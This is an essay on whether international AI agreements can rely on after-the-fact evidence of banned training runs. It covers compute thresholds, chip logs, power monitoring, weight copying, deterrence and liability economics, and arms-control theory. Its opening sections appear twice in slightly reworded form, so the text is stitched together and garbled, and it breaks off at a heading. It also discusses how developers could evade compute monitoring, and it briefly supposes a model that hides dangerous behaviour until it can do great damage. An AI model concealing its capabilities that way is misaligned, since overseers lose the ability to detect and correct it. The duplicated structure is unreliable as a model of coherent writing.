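# Whether AI agreements can rest on after-the-fact evidence of prohibited training

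## Training, deployment and the moment a violation is found

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, states could promise not to train AI models above a certain size, or to train them only under supervision. Other states would find it hard to check this promise during training. They may learn of a breach only once the model exists, and by then the developer may have started using it, sold access to it or posted it online for anyone to download.

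Three kinds of obligation could still apply when a violation is found. A deployment ban forbids putting the model to use. A disclosure duty obliges developers or states to declare training runs, models, tests or incidents. Penalties punish the violator, for example through fines on a company or sanctions against a state. People disagree about whether an agreement can rest on such obligations, backed by evidence found after the fact, or whether only controls on AI chips can stop a dangerous run in time.

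No treaty limiting AI training is in force as of December 2026. In autumn 2026, the White House and leading AI companies released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. Six companies signed it: Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The one-page document sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Treaty texts exist only as researchers' drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote one of the more detailed drafts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and concede that the political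 will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, wrote in late November that finding checks acceptable to both China and the United States will take further research and testing.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

The AI models at issue consist mostly of numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text or other data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. This takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. Later computation that substantially changes the weights also counts as a training run. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

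The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. The standard unit of hardware is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, puts the H100's full speed at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. That comes to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 100 H100s for about four months. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly a third as many operations. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

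A compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which an agreement bans a training run or requires its declaration. Proposals differ on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or for ways to verify them. Four give a threshold for an outright ban, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose the lowest because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. That limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

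### One banned run, from purchase to copying

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer in a member state secretly plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s. At full speed the chips would finish in 116 days, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. At half speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of such runs, training takes 231 days. The run crosses the legal limit on about day 23 and continues in violation for about seven months before the model is finished.

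The first step is to acquire the chips. Buying 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million at 2025 prices, and a purchase that size leaves records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources tie 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they estimate that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. The imaginary cluster is one per cent of that remainder. An established developer would not have to buy anything. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and could have set aside 10,000 without outsiders noticing much. Sales records are useful because they can show months ahead that somebody has the means to break the agreement, but they do not prove a breach.

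Once training starts, the cluster draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs large cooling equipment on a rather small building. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this to be about the smallest facility that satellites can reliably identify, but they warn that the figure comes from a single public analysis and assumes an owner who makes no effort to hide. Electricity records would also show the steady load, but a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter would produce similar records. Even at a known AI data centre, power use is weak evidence of the purpose of the work, since training and inference both keep chips busy. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and half for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's figures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could tell the two apart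 from power readings if a well-resourced state tried to deceive them.

Logs kept on the chips could provide more evidence. Shavit proposes firmware that occasionally records a trace of the weights in a chip's memory, which inspectors could later check against the developer's account of its training. In his example calculations, inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end. They could get evidence sooner by looking for smaller totals of computation and sampling chips on a rolling basis. On his assumptions, monthly sampling against the 10²⁵ limit would probably expose the hypothetical run in its third month, with about five months of training left. All of this requires chips with the firmware, and many chips already sold lack the hardware security features it needs.

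An engineer might report a prohibited training run before the first chip arrives, a year after the model's release, or never. Insiders can reveal the intention behind a run, which a power meter cannot detect. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge the value of whistleblower programmes uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

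Training ends in the eighth month. Deployment, meaning any use of the model, can then begin. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, such as writing its code or helping to build the next model, outsiders have no behaviour to examine. The developer can benefit from internal use even before training is complete. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the model Kimi K3, wrote in its July 2026 launch post on the Kimi website that late in K3's development, an early version of the model had done most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip programs.

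The developer may instead release the model to the public, either as an online service that leaves the weights on its own servers or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Either way, outsiders can now test it. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and an inspectorate could do the same. I would not base a sanctions case on such an estimate. The imaginary run is ten times over the limit, but two years of better methods, at the rate above, would cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of nine, so the developer could claim that better methods explain the scores.

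## Training, deployment and the moment a violation is found

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, states could promise not to train AI models above a certain size, or to train them only under supervision. Other states would find this promise hard to check during training. They may learn of a breach only once the model exists, and by then the developer may have started using it, sold access to it or posted it online for anyone to download.

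Three kinds of obligation could still apply once a violation is found. A deployment ban forbids using the model. A disclosure duty requires developers or states to report training runs, models, tests or incidents. Penalties punish the violator, for example with fines on a company or sanctions against a state. People disagree about whether an agreement can rest on such obligations, backed by evidence found after the fact, or whether only controls on AI chips can stop a dangerous run in time.

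No treaty limiting AI training is in force as of December 2026. The White House and leading AI companies released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in autumn 2026, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed it. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the one-page document sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Treaty texts exist only as drafts. One of the more detailed drafts is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They concede that the political will for such an agreement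 does not yet exist. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that finding checks acceptable to both of the leading AI powers will take further research and testing.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

The AI models at issue consist mostly of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text or other data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. This takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. Later computation that substantially changes the weights also counts as a training run. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

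The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Researchers usually measure hardware in H100s, after an Nvidia data-centre chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, uses a figure of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100 at full speed. At that speed, one chip performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and 100 chips would take about four months to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly a third as many operations as that run. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

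A compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which an agreement bans a training run or requires it to be declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that name a figure for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues proposed the lowest figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. It would already have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

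### One banned run, from purchase to copying

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer in a member state secretly plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s. At full speed, the chips would finish in 116 days, but chips in a large cluster rarely reach full speed. Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed when they estimate the cost of such runs. At that rate, the run would take 231 days, or nearly eight months. It would cross the legal limit on about day 23 and continue in violation for about seven more months before the model was finished.

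The first step is to acquire the chips, which cost a little over $300 million at 2025 prices, and a purchase that size leaves records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they estimate that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. The imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips is one per cent of that remainder. An established developer might not have to buy any chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 10,000 is well under one per cent of that. Sales records can reveal months ahead that somebody has the means to break the agreement, but they can't prove that anyone has broken it.

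Once training starts, the cluster draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs large cooling equipment on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect facilities down to about this size, but they warn that the figure rests on a single public analysis and assumes the owner makes no effort to hide. Electricity records would also show the steady load, but so would the records of a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. Even at a known AI data centre, power use reveals little about the purpose of the work, since training and inference both keep chips busy. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect inspectors to have trouble distinguishing training from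 inference by power readings if a well-resourced state tries to deceive them, unless the inspectors can also see the code.

Inspectors could learn more from logs kept on the chips. Shavit proposes firmware that occasionally records a trace of the weights in a chip's memory, for inspectors to check later against the developer's account of its training. His example calculations give a 90 per cent chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end. Inspectors can get evidence sooner by setting a lower trigger and sampling chips on a rolling basis. On his assumptions, monthly sampling against the 10²⁵ limit would probably expose the imaginary run in its third month, with about five months of training left. However, many chips already on the market lack the security features that the firmware needs.

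A whistleblower might report a prohibited training run before the first chip arrives, a year after the model's release, or never. Insiders can reveal the intention behind the run, which power meters cannot record. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge the value of whistleblower programmes uncertain, because so much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

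Training ends in the eighth month, and deployment, meaning any use of the model, can begin. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, to write its code or help build the next model, outsiders have no behaviour to examine. The developer can start to benefit in this way even before training is complete. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, wrote in its July 2026 launch post on the Kimi website that an early version of K3 had done most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip programs late in K3's development.

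Once a model is released, outsiders can test it. This is true whether the developer offers it as an online service and keeps the weights on its own servers, or publishes it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and an inspectorate could do the same. A sanctions case could hardly rest on that estimate alone, because the developer could claim that the scores came from better methods rather than more compute. The imaginary run is ten times over the limit, and two years of better methods, at a factor of three a year, would account for a factor of nine.

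Published weights help less than one might expect. A common approximation puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Anyone with the weights and the model's design can work out N. For K3, N is about 104 billion, so training would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP at around 16 trillion tokens. Whether it did is another matter: according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on the model's training, Moonshot disclosed neither D nor the type of chip, the number of chips or the hours they ran.

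### Why a finished model is unlike a half-built factory

Inspectors who find a half-built weapons plant can have it demolished before it produces anything. A finished model can already be used, and it has no fixed location where it could be destroyed. Shavit points out that once a banned training run has produced its weights, people can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. He leaves this problem outside the scope of his monitoring scheme, which is about whether dangerous models are created in the first place.

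The copying is as easy as he suggests. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and they take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese writer's estimate of what it costs to run the free model. They would fit on a portable disk, and a 10-gigabit connection would transfer them in about 20 minutes.

Shavit's remark about consumer hardware needs updating for the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, which 快刀青衣 prices at about 17 million yuan (well over two million dollars). A mid-sized company could afford that, but a hobbyist could not. Training takes far more hardware because the chips must constantly exchange updates, which inference does not require. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, even a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling on the outside, so satellites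 would do little to help find the copies. Shavit's remark still holds for smaller models, but with a delay. In 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched, on benchmarks, the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier, though developers may have tuned the small models for those benchmarks.

The weights might be copied, but a developer can prevent this for a while. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and that the most promising approach is security strong enough to keep the weights from ever leaving one data centre. If a violator guards its model this closely, perhaps for commercial reasons, other states have only one place to look until the weights are released publicly.

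The factory comparison also fails for unfinished models, because a half-built factory makes nothing, while a training run that inspectors stop halfway can leave a usable model. Shavit cites research on scaling in which a model's error falls at best with the logarithm of compute, so the second half of a run improves the model much less than the first. Stopping a 231-day run on day 200 would legally count as stopping it, but may make little difference to the model's performance.

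### When evidence arrives and where it comes from

After-the-fact evidence is evidence found once the training run has ended, and it can come from chips or from other sources. Chip logs that an inspector reads months after a run are one example. Evidence from other sources can also come early, as when a whistleblower reports a planned run. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish by timing even among measures that deal with chips: checks on chip activity catch a prohibited run as it happens, and audits of declared runs catch false declarations afterwards.

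| Source | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, registries of chip owners | Power draw, live checks, logs sampled monthly | Logs read months later, re-runs of declared training |
| Elsewhere | A whistleblower's account of the plan | Staff interviews, intelligence on the developer | The model's behaviour, published weights, a late whistleblower |

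Chip-use verification, which checks what computations a set of chips has performed, can produce evidence of a violation before or after the model is complete. Early evidence only gives someone the chance to intervene, whereas a before-the-fact control, such as a chip that will not work without a current licence, prevents the run or halts it before the model is complete.

For the next few years, the source of evidence will depend partly on which verification methods are ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people. Only those that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could get around the technical methods until further research improves them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025)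 say they think it is possible to verify data-centre training and deployment within a few years, given serious effort. An agreement signed tomorrow would rely on insiders and intelligence services, whose evidence may come early or very late.

The usefulness of late evidence depends on three quantities. The detection delay runs from the violation until other parties are confident it happened. The response time is how long they then need to act, a step that Koopmanschap and Barten leave open. The recoverable share is the part of the violator's gain that others can still take away. Suppose other states become confident about the imaginary run in its tenth month and need two more months to agree on a response. That is a long time in AI, where the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index. If the model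 is still in one guarded data centre, deleting it would prevent further use, though the developer would keep whatever the model had already helped it build. If the developer published the weights in month nine, deleting its own copy would not remove the copies others had downloaded, and the recoverable share would shrink to things like the developer's revenue and its access to foreign markets and chips.

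## Deterrence theory: when a later penalty is enough

The prospect of a later penalty can deter a developer from prohibited training. A developer that expects to lose its revenue, chips and foreign customers within a year may never start the run. Economists have studied since the 1960s how likely and how large a penalty has to be to deter a violation.

### Becker's condition

Gary Becker, an American economist, published the standard model in 1968. In a later reprint, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a person commits an offence if its expected value exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and money in some other way. Becker writes the expected value as

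EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value that the offender puts on a sum of money. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the threat works if p × f is at least as large as the gain, G. A 50 per cent chance of a fine of 200 cancels a gain of 100.

The relevant gain, G, is the advantage a developer gets from breaking the agreement compared with its best lawful option. If the agreement lets a developer train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and it trains one with 10²⁶ FLOP instead, G is the added value of the larger model, including benefits without a market price, such as a military lead.

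Becker shows how an authority could spend less on catching offenders. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the probability of conviction, p, and doubling the punishment, f, leaves deterrence unchanged and cuts spending on police and courts, so the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous punishment. He suggests that this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

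An AI agreement with weak detection could copy this by combining few inspections with ruinous sanctions. But people with judicial experience have long held that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. He cites early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that likelihood had the greater effect. Those findings may not apply to governments. A more serious problem is that sanctions have an upper limit, and when the chance of detection is low, deterrence can require a penalty larger than anyone is able to impose.

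### What recovery and delay change

In the basic condition, the offender keeps the gain and pays the fine out of it. After a banned training run, the violator may also lose the recoverable share of its gain. Call this share r and the penalty on top of it F. The penalty arrives later, so the violator values it today at F × d, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expected profit is then G − p × r × G − p × F × d, and the violation does not pay if

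F × d ≥ G × (1 − p × r) / p

The table gives the penalty needed for G = 100 and d = 1. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for AI training.

| Probability of detection (p) | Penalty needed if r = 0 | Penalty needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 920 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 31 |

Recovering 80 per cent of the gain lowers the required penalty by 80 in every row. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten, this removes most of the penalty, and a sanction of less than a third of the gain is enough. If they catch one in ten, the power to delete models reduces the required penalty only slightly.

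Delay raises the required penalty in two ways. In the middle row, the required penalty is 120. If sanctions arrive two years late and the violator discounts the future by 20 per cent a year, d is about 0.69 and the required penalty rises to 173. If the developer has also had time to publish the weights, so that r falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the required penalty rises to 259, more than double the original figure, even though inspectors are just as likely to detect the violation. A head of government who expects to leave office within two years may discount the future even more steeply.

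Under the same formula, a cap on penalties can make deterrence impossible. Suppose other states can impose a penalty of at most 50. If they can recover none of the violator's gain, no rate of detection is high enough to deter, because a violator who is certain of punishment still makes a profit of 50. If they can recover 80 per cent of the gain, they have to catch at least 77 per cent of violations.

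### When a safety rule works better than a later penalty

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examined how such limits affect the choice between making people pay for the harm they cause and regulating their behaviour in advance. He identified four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that the law should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment, at least in important respects.

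*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) describes three legal approaches, which are to prevent an act, punish the act, or punish only the harm that results. A fence around a reservoir prevents pollution, while a speeding ticket punishes an act whether or not anyone gets hurt. Penalties for banned training would also take this middle approach, punishing the training even if it caused no harm.

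A penalty for the act itself can deter people with far fewer assets than a penalty for the harm it causes. Shavell imagines an act that brings a person 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters only someone with assets of at least 500, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 cancels the benefit of 50. A penalty of 100 that is certain to follow the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50. But somebody has to discover the act, and a secret training run leaves no victim to report it.

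When the authorities know less about a danger than the people who create it, Shavell favours waiting for harm before imposing penalties, because harm is evidence that an act was dangerous. An AI company knows more about its own model than a ministry does, which supports later penalties. The support is weaker than it would be in an older industry, because AI developers are themselves unsure of the danger. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a regulator who sets rules in advance and cannot tell firms apart chooses one standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. A compute threshold has the same flaw, because two training runs of equal size can produce models with very different abilities.

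If a state trains the banned model, other governments know even less. They may be able to establish that the training run exceeded the limit without seeing any test results. Waiting for the model to cause harm would give them better information, but they may not want to accept that harm.

**Ability to pay.** Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. His example of such a firm is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI company is in the same position if its model could do more damage than the company is worth. A developer could also put itself in this position deliberately by training its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine responded in a similar way when the United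 States moved to lift the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, announcing that they would cut back shipments to the country in tankers they owned or managed.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) lists several ways lawmakers can counter this, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, prison sentences, and liability for a richer party that has some control over the injurer. For AI, the richer party could be the cloud company that rents out the chips, which could refuse to serve a careless developer. Another remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm. If there is a 1 per cent chance of $1 million in damage, the tax is $10,000, which a firm with $100,000 can pay even though it could not pay for the damage.

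Most of these remedies are hard to apply to a state. A large state has far more wealth than any company, but its penalty is limited to what other governments are able and willing to impose, and trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. No richer party could be made to pay for a state's violation. The closest thing to a minimum-asset rule would be a deposit that each member pays when it joins the treaty.

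**Escaping a lawsuit.** In Shavell's 1983 model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + a × q × min(h, y)

where a is the probability of an accident (which falls as x rises), q is the probability of a lawsuit after an accident, h is the harm, and y is the injurer's assets. Consider a developer worth $50 billion whose model could cause harm of $1 trillion, with an even chance that anyone could trace the harm to it. The developer takes as much care as if the harm were $25 billion, or 2.5 per cent of the real figure. An even chance may be generous for an open-weight model, since a criminal who runs a copy on private hardware may leave no sign of which model it was. For a state, q depends mostly on politics. Other governments may have good evidence and still prefer not to accuse an ally or a major trading partner.

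Penalties imposed only after harm usually cost less to administer, because most dangerous behaviour hurts nobody and so never leads to a case. Shavell guesses that punishing all dangerous behaviour would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as accident law does today. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012), he argues more generally that negligence costs less to enforce than regulation, because regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong.

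Very large training runs are an exception, because only a few developers have the chips for them and an inspectorate could work from a short list. Shavell also points out that regulators do best with things that are easy to check. They require a hotel to have sprinklers but let the owner decide how much wood to store in the basement. Chips, like sprinklers, are easier to check than a developer's care in testing its models. But if a state hides its chips, the list is no longer complete, and searching for them could cost more than any regulator's budget.

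In the 1983 model, regulation does better than liability when y or q is low enough. At intermediate values, combining the two is usually best, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the rule requires. If y or q is very low, adding liability to regulation changes nothing. An AI company that faces working courts and could cause harm of a few billion dollars probably falls in the intermediate range. For a state, or for a company whose model could cause a catastrophe, liability would add little or nothing to regulation.

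### Where the calculation fails

Harm too large for a violator to pay for is a smaller problem for a ban than for liability, because the penalty needed to deter a violation depends on the violator's gain rather than the harm. Suppose a banned training run could cause $1 trillion in damage but would earn the developer $1 billion. If the developer had a 50% chance of being caught and would keep the gain either way, a $2 billion penalty for the training itself would be enough, and a large company could pay it.

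Liability has the more ambitious purpose of making the developer take the whole harm into account. The textbook fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, so harm of $1,000 with a 25 per cent chance of detection calls for a fine of $4,000. People who gain more than the harm they cause will still go ahead and pay, which is acceptable under the theory. No company could pay the required sum for a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in the magazine Noema that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

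The condition also takes for granted that others can still punish the violator after detection. A sufficiently capable model might change that, for instance by giving a state military or cyber capabilities that make its neighbours afraid to impose sanctions. Let w be the probability that the run makes the violator immune in this way, and W the gain in that case. The condition becomes

F × d ≥ (G × (1 − p × r) + W × w / (1 − w)) / p

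In the earlier example, with G = 100, p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and d = 1, the penalty was 120. A 10 per cent chance of immunity raises it to 142 if an immune violator gains the same as an ordinary one, and to 342 if an immune violator gains 1,000. With a gain of 1,000 and a 50 per cent chance of immunity, the penalty is 2,120.

These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the ordinary logic of deterrence fails once a violator hopes to win outright, even if that hope is mistaken. A leader who is convinced that the first country with such a model will dominate the others has little reason to fear their sanctions. If the others believe this too, they have a strong reason to intervene before the model is finished, provided they still have time.

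Accidents are a different kind of failure because penalties work only on choices. A possible fine can make a developer more careful, but only about dangers it knows of. Shavell extends his 1983 model to injurers who underestimate the risk. They take too little care even if they expect to pay, and a regulator with better information can correct this by setting a standard. Shavell notes elsewhere that the regulator could also just tell them about the danger. Neither remedy is available if the regulator doesn't know about the danger either, which may well be true of a new kind of AI model. A developer can also break a compute limit by mistake, such as by miscounting its operations. A chip that stops at the limit would end that run regardless of the developer's intent.

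### The case for after-the-fact rules

The best argument for relying on later penalties is that nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so a ban strict enough to be safe will stop many harmless projects. Liability leaves the decision to the developer, who sees the test results first and can treat each model differently. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) relies on liability more than most. He is replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation exists.

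Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. He explains in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that the award would bankrupt the company, or the disaster would leave no working legal system to enforce it. Weil calls these risks uninsurable and proposes that courts charge for them earlier, by adding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss) in smaller cases related to the larger danger. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay out about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

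In its simplest form, the calculation divides the expected cost of the catastrophe by the probability of the smaller accident. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the same model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller, related accident, a punitive award of $10 billion for that accident makes the expected payment equal to the expected harm. The developer then has a reason to reduce the danger before anything goes wrong, and a court can impose the penalty as long as a moderately serious accident has happened and the developer can pay. Weil doesn't think there is a single correct estimate of the larger risk. He would let juries choose a reasonable one with the help of experts.

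Existing American law does not allow much of this. It requires proof of negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own proposal. He would replace the negligence requirement with strict liability, under which the injurer pays however careful it was. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities to which courts already apply strict liability. Weil's framework also includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a February talk he was to give on it (Harvard College, 2026).

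Critics worry that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would tie the size of the award to how much the measures that prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction, which safety researchers disagree about.

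The more damaging objection, which Weil concedes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, is that some catastrophes may come without a lesser accident first. In the example above, if the lesser accident has a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the award has to be $1 trillion, and the company again cannot pay. If the largest collectable award is $100 billion, lesser accidents have to be at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. That condition would not hold for a model that hides its dangerous behaviour until it can do great damage.

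Compulsory insurance could help with large awards, and it would also add a check before training or deployment, because an insurer can refuse cover. But Shavell finds that when insurers can't observe a client's precautions, compulsory cover can make the client less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability for companies could raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. Trout (2024) is more optimistic in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He takes nuclear power as a precedent for AI and argues that clear liability and mandatory insurance direct money towards risk modelling and safe design, but he does not regard them as a substitute for regulation.

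Weil also admits that liability does little about races. A laboratory that advances the state of the art can push its rivals to move faster and take less care. He thinks it neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first laboratory pay for what the others then do. This is a large gap for an international agreement, because fear of a rival's progress is one of the main reasons a member might break the rules.

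An agreement could still require its members to adopt liability laws of this kind for their own companies. The laws would apply only after a model had injured someone, so a developer that trained a banned model and used it secretly within the company would face no lawsuit. Members would also have to trust each other's courts to punish their own national champions. If a government had ordered the training itself, its courts would be unlikely to impose a penalty.

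## Arms control theory: why the time left to respond matters

When a government breaks an agreement, other governments have to respond themselves, and that takes time. Arms control specialists have worked on this problem since about 1960.

In January 1961, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The debate at the time was mostly about how to catch violations, above all of a proposed nuclear test ban. Iklé asked what would happen after a violation was caught. Even if inspectors are very likely to catch a violator, he wrote, the violator will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). He had examined the same problem a year earlier for the RAND Corporation,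 in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960).

Iklé was pessimistic about most of the possible reactions to a violation. People around the world soon forget it. Economic and political sanctions frighten cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country may prefer to drop the matter for the sake of other policies. Military responses can be restorative or punitive. A restorative response recreates the situation that would have existed without the agreement. This is a weak deterrent because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than before. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response would leave the cheat worse off, but the injured country has to show in advance that it would accept higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms race.

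In an AI agreement, the restorative response would be for the other members to suspend the limit and train an equally large model. A punitive response would impose a new disadvantage on the violator, such as losing its supply of chips.

### Effective verification

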